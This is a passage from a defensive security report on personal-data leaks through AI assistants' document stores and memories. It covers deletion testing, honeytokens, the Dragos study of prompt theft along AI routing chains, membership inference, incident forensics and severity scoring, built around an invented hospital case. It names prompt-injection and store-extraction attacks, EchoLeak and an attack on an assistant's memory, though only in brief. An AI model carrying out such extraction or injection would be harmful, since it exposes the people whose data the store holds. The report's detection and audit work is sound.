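|---|---|---|---|
| None, as a control | Unchanged | 21% | 20% |
| Original text only | Unchanged | 21% | 22% |
| Original text, then new summaries | The system rewrites them from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
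| Full purge | The system removes the code from them | 0% | 0% |
| Redaction | A marker replaces the code | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original left the summaries as revealing as before, just as the hospital's folder repair left M-553 in place. Every method that also dealt with the summaries removed all the codes. However, this part of the study used only 50 chat histories, and finding no codes in a sample that small is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

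The 20% figure probably understates the problem for real information. Chen and colleagues note that their search for exact strings misses paraphrases. A model summarising a conversation is also more likely to keep the fact that someone has changed jobs or fallen ill than a random code. Storing key facts instead of full messages lowered Gemma's recall only from 57% to 52%, so most of the useful personal information survived.

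*MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a different benchmark from that of Mudgal and colleagues, tests whether someone could still work out deleted facts from what remains. Wang and Zhang invented 113 people with 20 facts each, then deleted half of the facts. When they asked about the deleted facts directly, the four systems that deleted text revealed fewer than 1% of them. A fifth system, which kept everything and was only instructed to forget, revealed 17.0%.

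Related information that stayed in memory leaked much more. A model recovered 18.3% of deleted facts from other text about the same person. The benchmark also included pictures for 38 of the people. After Wang and Zhang removed every picture linked to a deleted fact, a model still recovered 36 of 300 facts (12.0%) from the person's other pictures. In one case, it inferred a deleted preference for diving in warm seas from images that included a dive watch and a coral reef. It recovered no facts without pictures and only one with pictures of other people, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. A further program that looked for and removed related pictures reduced the rate to 2.0%, but it also removed 21% of the pictures the person had wanted to keep.

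Wang and Zhang call all of these leaks, but in this report's terms they are exposures. The results also show that a deletion can remove every copy and still fail the person who requested it. A tester should also check that the assistant still has the information it was supposed to keep, which *MemSecBench* scores separately from removal. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing deletion together with access control, which makes sense for shared memories because a fact may be gone for one user and still available to another.

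### How far to trust a panel of judges

Wang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges because a text search can find a code but would miss a hint. Each judge received the deleted fact, the question and the answer, and voted "leaked", "not leaked" or "ambiguous". An answer counted as a leak if at least two judges voted "leaked". Ambiguous votes counted as "not leaked".

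Two people then labeled 100 of the answers. They agreed with each other on 94%, and the panel agreed with them on 92%. When the panel's judges were unanimous, their verdict matched the human one in 96 to 100% of cases. When only one judge voted "leaked", the majority rule recorded no leak, but the two people agreed with that in only 37.5% of cases and otherwise sided with the lone judge.

The arithmetic of majority voting explains how this can happen. If each judge independently recognises a leak with probability *p*, the panel recognises it with probability:

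P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each judge spots an obvious leak 90% of the time, the panel spots it 97% of the time. If each judge spots a hint only 40% of the time, the panel spots it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Sending every answer with at least one "leaked" vote to a human reviewer would catch 78% of such hints, but it would also produce more false alarms. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. In practice, models often miss the same things, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

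The reviewer should first check that the question didn't give the answer away. They should then compare the answer with one from an assistant that never had access to the fact, because a model may correctly guess a common preference or the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the answer still seems too specific to be a guess, the reviewer should find the stored text or picture that supplied it. The judges in Wang and Zhang's study couldn't do this because they saw neither the pictures nor the rest of the person's profile. A fact that the assistant implies without stating still counts as a leak if a reader who knows the people involved would understand it.

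In the hospital case, the group should test the deletion of M-553 by asking questions from the ward manager's account and those of all three colleagues who received answers based on it. Any of their assistants may have saved part of an answer as a personal memory, which would remain after the group deleted the team's copy. The tester should turn off memory saving first, or the test may write the fact back into the store. The tester should ask more than one or two questions, but even ten would miss a surviving copy about 11% of the time if it showed up in one answer out of five, so the group should also search the memory store for entries that list file P-1147 or M-553 as a source.

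## Planted records and tests from outside the system

A honeytoken is a false but believable record or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use needs an explanation. This avoids much of the work of telling harmful reads from harmless ones, which most checks on a store have to do. A honeytoken can also raise an alarm after text has left the system, where the operator has no logs. People outside the system can plant records too, if they suspect that someone else's assistant is answering from their documents.

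### Where to plant false records

NVIDIA describes a common type of honeytoken in which a service generates a unique hostname (the part of a web address that identifies a computer) and sends an alert when anyone looks it up. A cloud key to an empty account works similarly, because the cloud provider records each attempt to use it.

Each location needs its own honeytoken. If the same false key were in a document folder and a team memory, an alert couldn't show which one had leaked. The operator also needs a register of where each token is, kept outside any store the assistant searches. The invented hospital group's register might look like this.

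| Token | Location | False content | Permitted readers | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-01 | Personnel folder | File on an employee who doesn't exist, with a unique web address | Two security staff | Retrieval for anyone else, or a lookup of the address |
| H-02 | Ward 7 team memory | Login for a rota system that doesn't exist | Ward 7 team | A read by anyone outside the team, or a login attempt |
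| H-03 | A test user's personal memory | Appointment with an invented consultant | The test user | A read for any other user |
| H-04 | Full-text log archive | Cloud key to an empty account | Nobody | Any use of the key |

The alarm for H-01 can't be triggered by opening the file, because the indexing software opens every file. Virus scanners and programs that preview links may also look up the address. After planting a token, the group should run a normal sync, see which of its own systems set off the alert, and exclude them. NVIDIA says canaries have few false positives "when placed properly", and much of the work of placing them is finding these harmless systems.

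A false record can also mislead honest users. If a nurse asks how to see her rota, the assistant might offer her the login from H-02. Tokens in a live store should therefore concern something its users would never ask about. For agent memory, test accounts are safer where possible, because a stray entry can change the answers to unrelated questions.

The operator needs to check tokens in memory after the system summarises or merges entries. A false appointment may survive summarising better than the random codes in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it still needs checking. If a token's wording has changed, the operator should record the new version in the register.

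H-01 would not have caught the ward manager's retrieval on 16 March, because her question returned parts of a different file. The group could make the token more useful by having an ordinary staff account ask the assistant about the invented employee every night. While permissions work, the assistant finds nothing. On the night of 2 March, it would have retrieved the invented employee's file, and the group would have known that the folder was open to all staff.

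### What an alarm proves

If a person or program uses the key in H-04, the group knows that someone or something has read that copy of the key or a copy made from it. The reader could be a thief, a curious administrator or a program that tries every key it finds. FINOS recommends responding to an alert by identifying the source, working out how much leaked, and taking remedial action, which may mean no longer using the model that received the data.

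An alert gives only the latest time at which the theft could have happened. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a group of decoy servers from which thieves took 53 false AWS credentials in six days, trying to run a cheap AI model with them within ten seconds of each theft. Other attackers start small and come back. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a key on GitHub, and attackers began trying it within minutes. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. A single failed attempt to use a false key therefore deserves the same response as repeated attempts.

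The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence than an alert. The thief may have taken other records, recognised the false one, or wanted only to read the documents, not to use the keys in them. The alert may also be broken, so the group should trigger each token from time to time to test it.

### The odds of an alarm

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance that a honeytoken catches a thief. They studied agents that have passwords and keys in their prompts, but the reasoning also works for records in a store. Suppose that there are *m* real records and *k* false ones, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random. If β is the probability that the alert fails when the thief takes a false record, then:

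P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If a store holds 40 real records and 10 false ones, and the alert fails 5% of the time, a thief who picks one record at random has a 10/50 × 0.95, or 19%, chance of triggering an alert. Over ten independent picks, the chance of no alert is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%.

Those ten picks may not be independent. If the alerts fail because the mailbox that receives them is full, they all fail together. In that case, the chance of detection is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 85%, and it cannot exceed 95% however much the thief takes.

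The formula also shows why scattering a few tokens over a large store is a poor idea. Suppose the invented hospital group hides ten false documents among its 50,000 real ones. A thief who copies 883 documents at random, the number of chunks in the earlier extraction example, would set off an alarm only about 15% of the time. If the same ten tokens were in a personnel collection of 1,000 documents, a thief who copied 200 of those documents would set off an alarm about 85% of the time. Real questions don't retrieve documents at random, though, so a token that matches no likely question may never come up, even if the thief obtains most of the collection.

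The calculation holds only if the thief cannot tell the false records from the real ones. In the first example, a thief who recognises eight of the ten false records can be caught only by the other two, so the chance of detection falls from 19% to under 5% for one pick, and from 88% to about 37% for ten. A thief who recognises all ten will never trigger an alert. For this reason, Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption and "not a security theorem".

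They try to make false credentials convincing by generating them from the character patterns of real ones, since credentials made from a template can have telltale lengths or prefixes. They also keep labels out of the prompt, so an attacker has to guess which key opens the database. In their prototype, the software that runs the agent's tools gets the real credentials from a separate list. False documents need similar care, because a personnel file with no edit history might look odd beside the real ones.

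Their experiments show how much the failure rate β depends on the alert. In a small set of scenarios, a program that scans the agent's answers caught 99% of leaked honeytokens. Against a broader set of attacks, the same kind of scan on its own detected only 30%, although it raised no false alarms. Such a scan can miss a token that the model has encoded or reworded. In 50 simulated conversations where attackers extracted secrets a little at a time, a honeytoken check detected 6%. An alert triggered when someone uses the key avoids part of this problem, because a thief has to recover the exact key before trying it.

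### The Dragos study

Honeytokens can also show what happens to a prompt after it leaves the organisation. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested this between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

A request to an AI service often passes through several companies, each of which can read the text. A router forwards it, possibly through a reseller, to one of many hosting providers, which run the models. Moore's team sent nearly two million requests to such services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each request carried a web address unique to that request, a false login, and a working AWS key to an empty account. The team mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds included a system it couldn't identify.

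UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that Moore sent each secret token in only one request to one provider. Any later use of a token could therefore be traced to a specific request, model and route.

The team found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, in the second half of October, they stole about 200 of the false keys and tried some within hours. They looked for stored files and passwords in the AWS accounts, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own users so they could return. In total, the false keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

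Moore also concluded that the attackers were copying data at the point where requests entered one provider's systems, because that provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. In *Dragos*, an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Moore tested which resellers passed data on by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and tracking which routes led to someone using the secrets in them.

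Many services offer "Zero Data Retention", a promise not to store prompts or answers. Moore found that more than half of the requests sent to a Chinese AI laboratory's models from July to October led to visits from the laboratory's systems to the secret addresses. Among requests marked for no data collection or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. The settings clearly didn't prevent the visits, but the higher share doesn't mean they made visits more likely, because the marked requests may have taken different routes. Requests to some American hosting companies led to the same visits.

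Some addresses were opened long after the request. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes one that someone in China opened 24 days later, followed by several other devices. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Dragos as saying that others were opened months later and that one appeared in an internal company chat in China. An automatic program could explain a single visit but hardly a link in a chat, so at least one person probably saw that part of the prompt. Moore's explanation is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first service that receives the request.

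OpenRouter, a large router, responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the individual model services it can send requests to. It said that nobody had broken into its systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed providers. Both articles report that Together AI, Phala and Novita published disclosures, which ENTER.CO summarises.

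| Company | What it disclosed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests for one DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

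Novita's error lasted 167 days. Customers would have had trouble noticing it, because the answers presumably still came from the model they had asked for.

### What the study means for documents and memories

A provider or thief who can copy a whole prompt also gets the retrieved passages and memories in it, even if the store is secure and its access log shows nothing suspicious. The Dragos study is good evidence that an organisation using an outside model can leak data this way, and that a retention setting is not enough to prevent it. This doesn't apply to the invented hospital group's leak, because the assistant there runs on the group's own model server.

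The study didn't test a document store or an agent's memory. Moore's team wrote the requests itself, so the results don't show how often retrieved passages leak in ordinary use. They also don't give a general leak rate for AI providers. If each of the two million requests carried a key, the 200 stolen in the worst case come to one in 10,000, but the thefts were concentrated at particular providers, whose customers faced a much higher risk. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the same systems handled them. This inference is reasonable, but the planted keys can't confirm it.

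The study probably missed some leaks as well, because it could not detect a thief who read the prompts for their business content without using a key or opening a link.

An operator can extend Moore's method to a store by planting a false document that contains a unique address, then having a test account ask a question that retrieves it. The passage then goes to the outside model by the normal route. If each provider receives a different document, a visit to an address would identify the provider through which the document leaked. The same test works for a false memory planted in a test account. OpenRouter has said it will adopt Moore's tests permanently and require endpoints to pass a check before they regain the zero-retention label.

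### Testing someone else's store

The people whose documents end up in a store often don't run it. Suppose, in another invented example, that the hospital group suspects that a software company loaded the group's internal nursing guideline into a commercial assistant. The group can ask the assistant questions but can't see the store or the logs.

The group can run a version of the membership inference attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* to find out whether its guideline is in the store. It writes 20 questions whose answers depend on details of the guideline, and the assistant gets 14 right.

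How strong this evidence is depends on how the assistant would have scored without the guideline. If it would have answered each question correctly 30% of the time from general medical knowledge, the chance of 14 or more correct answers is only about one in 3,800. If it would have been right half the time, the chance is about one in 17. The group can't measure the actual rate because it can't remove the guideline from the company's store and ask again.

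In *S-RAG* (2025), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, the auditor builds a "shadow" RAG system with known contents, learns how its answers differ when a text is in the store, and uses those differences to test whether the suspect system holds the text. The paper reports that this improved accuracy by 19.9% over the best earlier method it tested. S-RAG is more useful for deciding which systems to investigate than for proving misuse, because accuracy combines missed documents with false accusations, and a company accused of misuse will care only about the false accusations. The shadow system may also behave differently from the real one.

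Accuracy matters even more when an owner tests many documents. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an audit of 1,000 documents would wrongly flag about ten as present in a store that held none of them.

### Planted numbers and watermarks

Owners can get much stronger evidence if they prepare their documents in advance. The hospital group could add an invented telephone extension, a random six-digit number, to the copy of the guideline that it gives the software company. An assistant that had never received that copy would have a one in a million chance of guessing the number, so the group would no longer need to estimate what the assistant could answer without it.

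Researchers have used this idea to trace which scrapers, the programs that collect web pages, supply data to AI systems. PulseAugur's *New method identifies LLM web scrapers using unique tokens* describes websites that showed each visiting scraper a different token. The researchers then questioned 22 AI systems in commercial use. If a system repeatedly produced the token shown to one scraper, that scraper was probably supplying its data.

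If the assistant repeats a planted number, the text reached the system, but it isn't necessarily in a document store. The model might have learned the number in training, or the assistant might have searched the web. The group can distinguish these cases by changing the number in the copy it supplies. If the assistant gives the new number a few days later, it is probably reading a store that someone updates, because companies don't usually retrain a model that quickly. If the document is on a website, the server's log would show whether the assistant fetched the page when it was asked.

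A single planted number is easy to lose if the assistant leaves it out of its answers. A watermark spreads the evidence through the whole text. *Ward* (2025) proposes having a language model rewrite the owner's documents with a slight preference for certain words, chosen by a secret key. Readers shouldn't notice, but answers based on the documents tend to pick up the same preference. In the basic form of this test, a share γ of all words counts as preferred. If *g* of the *n* words in the answers are preferred, the score is:

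z = (g − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Suppose that half of all words are preferred and that the group collects 2,000 words of answers. Without the watermark, about 1,000 of them would be preferred. If the group counts 1,100, *z* is about 4.5, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about four times in a million. The calculation treats words as independent, so a careful auditor would count a repeated phrase only once.

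The group needs enough text for this, and an assistant that heavily rewords its sources will weaken the signal. A watermark can't help with documents that someone took before the owner added it. It is also unsuitable for a laboratory result or a drug dose, where the wording can't safely change.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses planted entries to answer another question, which is how well a privacy method hides the examples in a model's prompt. It adds unique strings to the examples and asks questions designed to bring them out. Some privacy methods promise a limit ε, called the privacy budget, on how much any one entry can affect the output. If the auditor's test reports the entry in a share TPR of runs that include it, and a share FPR of runs that don't, the promise requires:

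TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

If a test reports the entry in 60% of runs where it is present and 3% of runs where it is absent, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3. A vendor who had promised a budget of 1 would have to explain that result if there were enough runs to rule out chance. In *ContextLeak*, the measurements closely follow the promised budgets. The test requires adding and removing entries, so an operator or an auditor hired by the operator can run it, but an outsider with only chat access can't.

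### When the evidence would persuade someone else

A judge, a regulator or the accused company has no reason to trust the owner's account of a test. The hospital group should therefore choose its number at random and leave it with an independent person, such as a notary, before giving anyone the guideline. It should record everyone who receives the number, because a copy published elsewhere would give the company an innocent explanation for having it.

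The independent person should then question the assistant, or watch while the group does so. The questions must not contain the planted number, and some should be about extensions that the group lodged with the notary but never placed in a document. If the assistant produces the planted number and none of the others, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The record should cover every question, including the failures, because an owner who asks 500 questions and reports only the best three can make almost any system appear to leak.

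Membership inference without planted material rarely meets this standard, though it may justify a formal request for the company's records. Even a perfect test can only show that the assistant has the text. Whether the company was allowed to use it depends on the contract under which the hospital group provided it.

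## Confirming and classifying an incident

An alarm or a complaint is only a reason to investigate. To confirm a leak, an investigator has to show that the information is real, that it came from the store, and that it reached someone with no right to it. Deleting the offending entry is the obvious repair, but it can destroy this evidence, so investigators should collect the evidence first.

### Copy the evidence before repairing anything

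The invented hospital group made this mistake. On 29 May an administrator deleted M-553, the summary in Ward 7's team memory, without first copying its text. The answers given to U-2950 and U-3078 still exist, but each may have repeated only part of the summary. Without the summary's text, nobody can check what else it contained or ask the assistant the same question with and without it. A backup of the memory store from the night before might still hold a copy, so the investigator should secure that backup before a newer one replaces it.

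The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on incidents involving language models recommends reversible containment that stops ongoing harm first. For a suspected data exposure, it suggests disabling the affected source or restricting the assistant to a smaller group of users. The hospital could have changed the scope of M-553 from the Ward 7 team to the investigator alone. This would have stopped further reads as quickly as deletion did, while keeping the text.

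The investigator should next copy the evidence that will disappear soonest, which at the hospital is the text of questions and answers. The investigator should also pause syncs and any job that merges memories, because both overwrite evidence. After the sync of 20 April replaced the faulty "all staff" label in the index, the old label remained only in the retrieval log.

A useful copy of a chunk or memory includes its version, access label or scope, and source links, along with the model version and settings in use at the time. The investigator should hash each copy and record who made it and when, so others can check that nobody has altered it. The copies contain the leaked text, so they belong in a restricted folder that the assistant doesn't index.

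### Did the information come from the store?

If the answer U-3078 received on 29 May said that a named nurse could not work nights until July on medical advice, the model might have invented this, learned it in training, found it on the web, or taken it from something U-3078 typed earlier in the conversation.

The transcript is enough to confirm or rule out the last possibility. To test for invention and training knowledge, the investigator can put the question to the same version of the model with retrieval, memory and web search turned off, and tell it to guess if it doesn't know. Without that instruction, the model may decline to answer, which would make a lucky guess look less likely than it is.

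If 30 attempts never produce a medical reason, the true rate of guessing it could still be as high as about 10%. Illness is an easy guess for someone who has stopped working nights, so the month is better evidence of a leak. If the model guesses the reason one time in ten and the month one time in twelve, and the two guesses are independent, it will get both right about one time in 120.

If the model produces the detail without access to the store, the answer doesn't show that the store leaked. The model may be leaking memorised training data, a problem that Zhang and colleagues list separately from authorisation failures in retrieval and disclosure through shared memory. An organisation that has further trained a model on its own documents should take this possibility seriously, because deleting a chunk or a memory wouldn't remove what the model had learned.

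Investigators can also be too quick to dismiss an answer as invented. If the personnel file lists June as the end of the restriction and the answer lists July, U-3078 has still learned that a colleague has a medical restriction. Asking the assistant where it got the information doesn't help much, since its explanation can be plausible but false.

A match with a stored record is stronger evidence. The investigator uses the answer's identifier to find the chunks and memories that the system supplied, then compares names, dates and other specific details, since the wording may have changed. The comparison must use the records as they were on the day of the answer. If personnel staff have edited file P-1147 since March, the current text may lack the detail, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the answer was invented.

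A match doesn't prove a leak if the reader could have got the same fact from a permitted source. The ward's rota, for example, would show anyone on the team that the nurse had no night shifts, but not the medical reason. The investigator should list every record in the prompt that contained the fact and check the reader's rights to each. If the assistant could have given the same answer from the rota alone, M-553 was exposed but the answer leaked nothing.

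### Who received it?

A log entry identifies an account, which several people may use. On a hospital ward, staff may share a computer that stays logged in as whoever arrived first, so someone else could have seen the answer given to U-2950 on 11 May. Shift records and the next few questions from the account may show who was at the computer.

The investigator also needs to establish separately whether the system supplied the text to the model, whether the answer repeated it, and whether a person read the answer. The records and the complaint establish all three for U-3078. The surviving answer establishes the first two for U-2950. Only the first is certain for U-1764 and the ward manager.

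Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but a careless question can cause another leak. Asking U-1764, "Did you see that she can't work nights for medical reasons?" discloses the information to someone who may never have read it. It is safer to ask what U-1764 remembers of the assistant's answer on 14 April.

### What else holds a copy?

The investigator first follows the source links from P-1147, R-20417 and M-553 to any derived copies, and from those to further copies. They then search by meaning for copies that the system made without recording a source. They also need to check caches, personal memories, exported chats and emails.

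The complaint can contain a copy of the leaked information. If U-3078 pasted the answer into a helpdesk ticket and the assistant indexes helpdesk tickets, the nurse's medical restriction is searchable again, perhaps by more people than before. An investigator who uses the assistant to look for copies can create more in the same way, so searching the stores directly is better.

Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere, so the case file should record which places the investigator searched, how, and on what date. Finding no copies in the team memory, for example, is little evidence that none exist elsewhere.

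### Classifying the incident

The Isle of Man guidance sorts incidents into data exposure, prompt injection, abuse of an agent or its tools, unsafe handling of output, and supply-chain problems. An incident can have more than one label. The labels help responders choose a quick containment measure, but they mix causes with consequences, and EchoLeak would fit at least three of them.

Classifying incidents on separate axes avoids this problem. Bodea and colleagues treat attacks mainly as a way to cause leakage, so the same kind of leakage can result from an attack or an accident. They also find that where information leaks determines where a remedy would go, which is a reason to record the store and the route separately.

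| Axis | Possible values | Personnel folder (invented) | Summary M-553 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Document index, agent memory | Document index | Agent memory |
| Route | Wrong label, extraction, hidden instruction, surplus text, wrong scope, tool call, outside provider | Wrong label | Wrong scope, after a wrong label |
| Cause | Accident, attack, misuse by an insider, unknown | Accident | Accident |
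| Recipient | None known, colleague, other customer, outside company, public | Ward manager for P-1147; none known for the other files | Three members of the Ward 7 team |
| Kind of data | Personal, financial, health, credentials, trade secrets | Personnel files, some with diagnoses | One nurse's medical restriction |
| Strength of evidence | Exposed, probably leaked, confirmed | Probably leaked for P-1147; exposed for the others | Confirmed for two readers; probably leaked to U-1764 |
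| Copies | None found, some remain, not yet searched | Logs and M-553's derivatives | Surviving answers; personal memories not yet searched |

An incident is *exposed* if information was exposed but there is no record that anyone obtained it. It is *probably leaked* if the system supplied the information to a model answering someone with no right to it, but the answer no longer exists. Classifying it as *confirmed* requires a surviving output, or equally good evidence of what someone received, that matches a stored record the recipient had no right to.

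These values apply separately to each recipient and file. Calling the whole case "confirmed" would suggest that every file in the folder had leaked, while calling it "exposed" would leave out the two confirmed readers. The folder and the summary should be linked entries in one case, because they share a cause but have different recipients and needed different fixes.

Reports should allow "unknown" as a cause. A lack of suspicious questions is weak evidence of an accident, since some extraction attacks use ordinary-looking questions. The classification will change as evidence arrives. On 29 May, M-553 looked like a fault in the assistant's memory, and only its source links revealed the permission fault behind it.

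### Which OWASP and ATLAS entries apply?

Security teams often also want a standard label so they can compare incidents across organisations. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two relevant lists. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is the current list for applications built on language models. This list covers a model that is a component of an application, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti. The other list, first published in December 2025, covers agents that use tools and carry memory between sessions. Both lists apply to an assistant like the hospital's.

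MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so a leak without an attacker does not fit naturally into it, even if the consequences are serious.

The table gives the closest entries, which in several rows are a matter of judgement.

| Case | OWASP language-model list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital folder with a wrong label | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | None |
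| Summary M-553 | LLM02; LLM09 | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning, on a broad reading | None |
| Questions that order the assistant to copy out its store | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM02 | None | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection |
| EchoLeak | LLM01; LLM02; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0051 |
| The attack on Claude's memory | LLM01; LLM02; LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI01; ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | AML.T0051 |
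| A doctor who looks up her neighbour | LLM02, by its title | None | None |

The folder fits three entries because each describes a different aspect of the same fault. LLM02 covers what the recipient learns. LLM08 covers material in the prompt that users aren't meant to see, including retrieved text. LLM09 covers the index. Its 2025 version, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, specifically mentions inadequate or misaligned access controls, and Invicti reports that the entry's scope hasn't changed. EchoLeak also falls under LLM10, because the 2026 edition covers software that automatically fetches resources named in an answer, and the image in Copilot's answer was fetched this way.

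M-553 is harder to classify. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of ASI06 explains that the entry concerns agents that carry untrusted input forward. The hospital's personnel file was genuine and nobody had tampered with it, so by that definition ASI06 doesn't apply. However, *OWASP ASI06*, a guide from the security vendor PointGuard AI, also includes the case of one customer's vectors turning up in another's results, which is closer to M-553 than to poisoning. Two careful teams could therefore classify the same leak differently, and a count of ASI06 incidents might or might not include accidental ones.

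Identifiers need a year because LLM08 meant Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025 and means Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an unofficial guide that matches entries across such lists, still uses the 2025 numbers. It is also the source of the ATLAS identifier in the table, which an investigator should check against MITRE's current catalogue before using it in a report. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the titles of ASI01 and ASI06, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the title of ASI02. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 language-model list maps each risk to specific versions of ATLAS and eight other frameworks, which makes the list a better starting point than a third-party guide.

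An entry's rank doesn't measure how serious a particular incident is. OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. An internal permission fault like the hospital's would probably never appear in such a database.

The older scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability is simpler. Responders following the Isle of Man guidance check whether sensitive data was accessed or shared, whether the assistant changed anything it shouldn't have, and whether the system is down or running up unexpected costs. Every case in the table mainly concerns confidentiality, so the scheme barely distinguishes them. But it does show that a memory can also damage integrity, which the OWASP labels can obscure. If M-553 misstated the nurse's restriction and the ward manager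 planned shifts around it, the harm would go beyond disclosure.

### Scoring severity with ENISA's formula

None of these labels measures the harm to the people whose data leaked. One published method that does is ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), which the EU's network and information security agency developed with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. It defines severity as the magnitude of the potential impact on individuals and calculates it as:

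SE = DPC × EI + CB

*SE* is the severity, *DPC* (data processing context) is how damaging the data could be, *EI* is the ease of identifying the person, and *CB* is the circumstances of the breach.

The assessor begins with the type of data. If several types apply, the highest resulting score counts.

| Type of data | Starting DPC | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | Name, contact details, education |
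| Behavioural | 2 | Location, habits, preferences |
| Financial | 3 | Income, transactions, invoices |
| Sensitive | 4 | Health, political affiliation, sexual life |

Context can move any of these scores up or down within the range of 1 to 4. In ENISA's example, a list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 from a seller of luxury cars, 3 from a pharmacy for people with diabetes, and 4 if the people work undercover for the police. A medical certificate that only confirms good health drops from 4 to 1. Data that was already public or is known to be wrong can also score lower. The assessor has to explain any change from the starting score. Passwords have no category of their own and take the score of whatever they unlock.

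The table for sensitive data mistakenly describes the lowest score, 1, as a reduction "by 1" from the starting score of 4. The worked examples make clear that 1 is the intended score.

Ease of identification has four values: 0.25 (negligible), 0.5 (limited), 0.75 (significant) and 1 (maximum). A full name scores 0.25 in a country where many people share it, and 1 if it appears with a date of birth and email address. Ease of identification also depends on the audience, which is important for agent memory. If a summary omits the nurse's name but mentions "the colleague who stopped working nights in March", the Ward 7 team might know exactly who it is, while an outsider might not be able to identify anyone.

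Assessors then add points for the circumstances.

| Circumstance | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | At risk, with no evidence of unlawful processing | Known recipients | Unknown number of recipients |
| Integrity | Altered, with no incorrect use identified | Possibly misused, but recoverable | Possibly misused and not recoverable |
| Availability | Easily restored | Temporarily unavailable | Permanently lost |
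| Malicious intent | None | – | Present |

Unlike the scores for types of data, these points add up, because one breach can involve several circumstances. The lowest possible score is 0.25 and the highest is 6.

| Score | Level | Likely effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Low | Minor inconvenience, easily overcome |
| 2 to below 3 | Medium | Significant inconvenience, such as extra costs or stress |
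| 3 to below 4 | High | Serious consequences, such as losing a job |
| 4 or more | Very high | Possibly irreversible consequences |

Finally, the assessor flags breaches that affect more than 100 people and breaches in which strong encryption makes the data unintelligible, but these flags don't change the score.

ENISA called the method a working document that it planned to develop into a final tool, and still lists it among its publications. *Assessing the severity of personal data breaches according to GDPR* (2018), a paper by the consultancy Advisera, applied the method under the EU's data protection law, and an undated online calculator, *Risk assessment made simple*, follows its steps. These examples show that people kept using the method after 2013, but not how common it is today or that any regulator expects it. ENISA warns that the scores don't indicate legal consequences, so they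 can't replace the legal test for notification.

### The hospital case, scored twice

Suppose the invented personnel folder holds named files on 240 employees, some of which include a diagnosis. The first calculation covers every file except P-1147 for the period when the folder was open to all staff. It assumes the investigator has found no evidence that anyone obtained those files. The second covers only what can be learned about the contents of M-553 from the two surviving answers.

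| | Folder: exposure with no proven reader | M-553: leak with known readers |
|---|---|---|
| DPC | 4, because some files contain diagnoses | 3, because readers can guess at a health condition |
| EI | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 0 | 0.25 |
| Integrity, availability, malicious intent | 0 | 0 |
| Severity | 4 × 1 + 0 = 4 | 3 × 1 + 0.25 = 3.25 |
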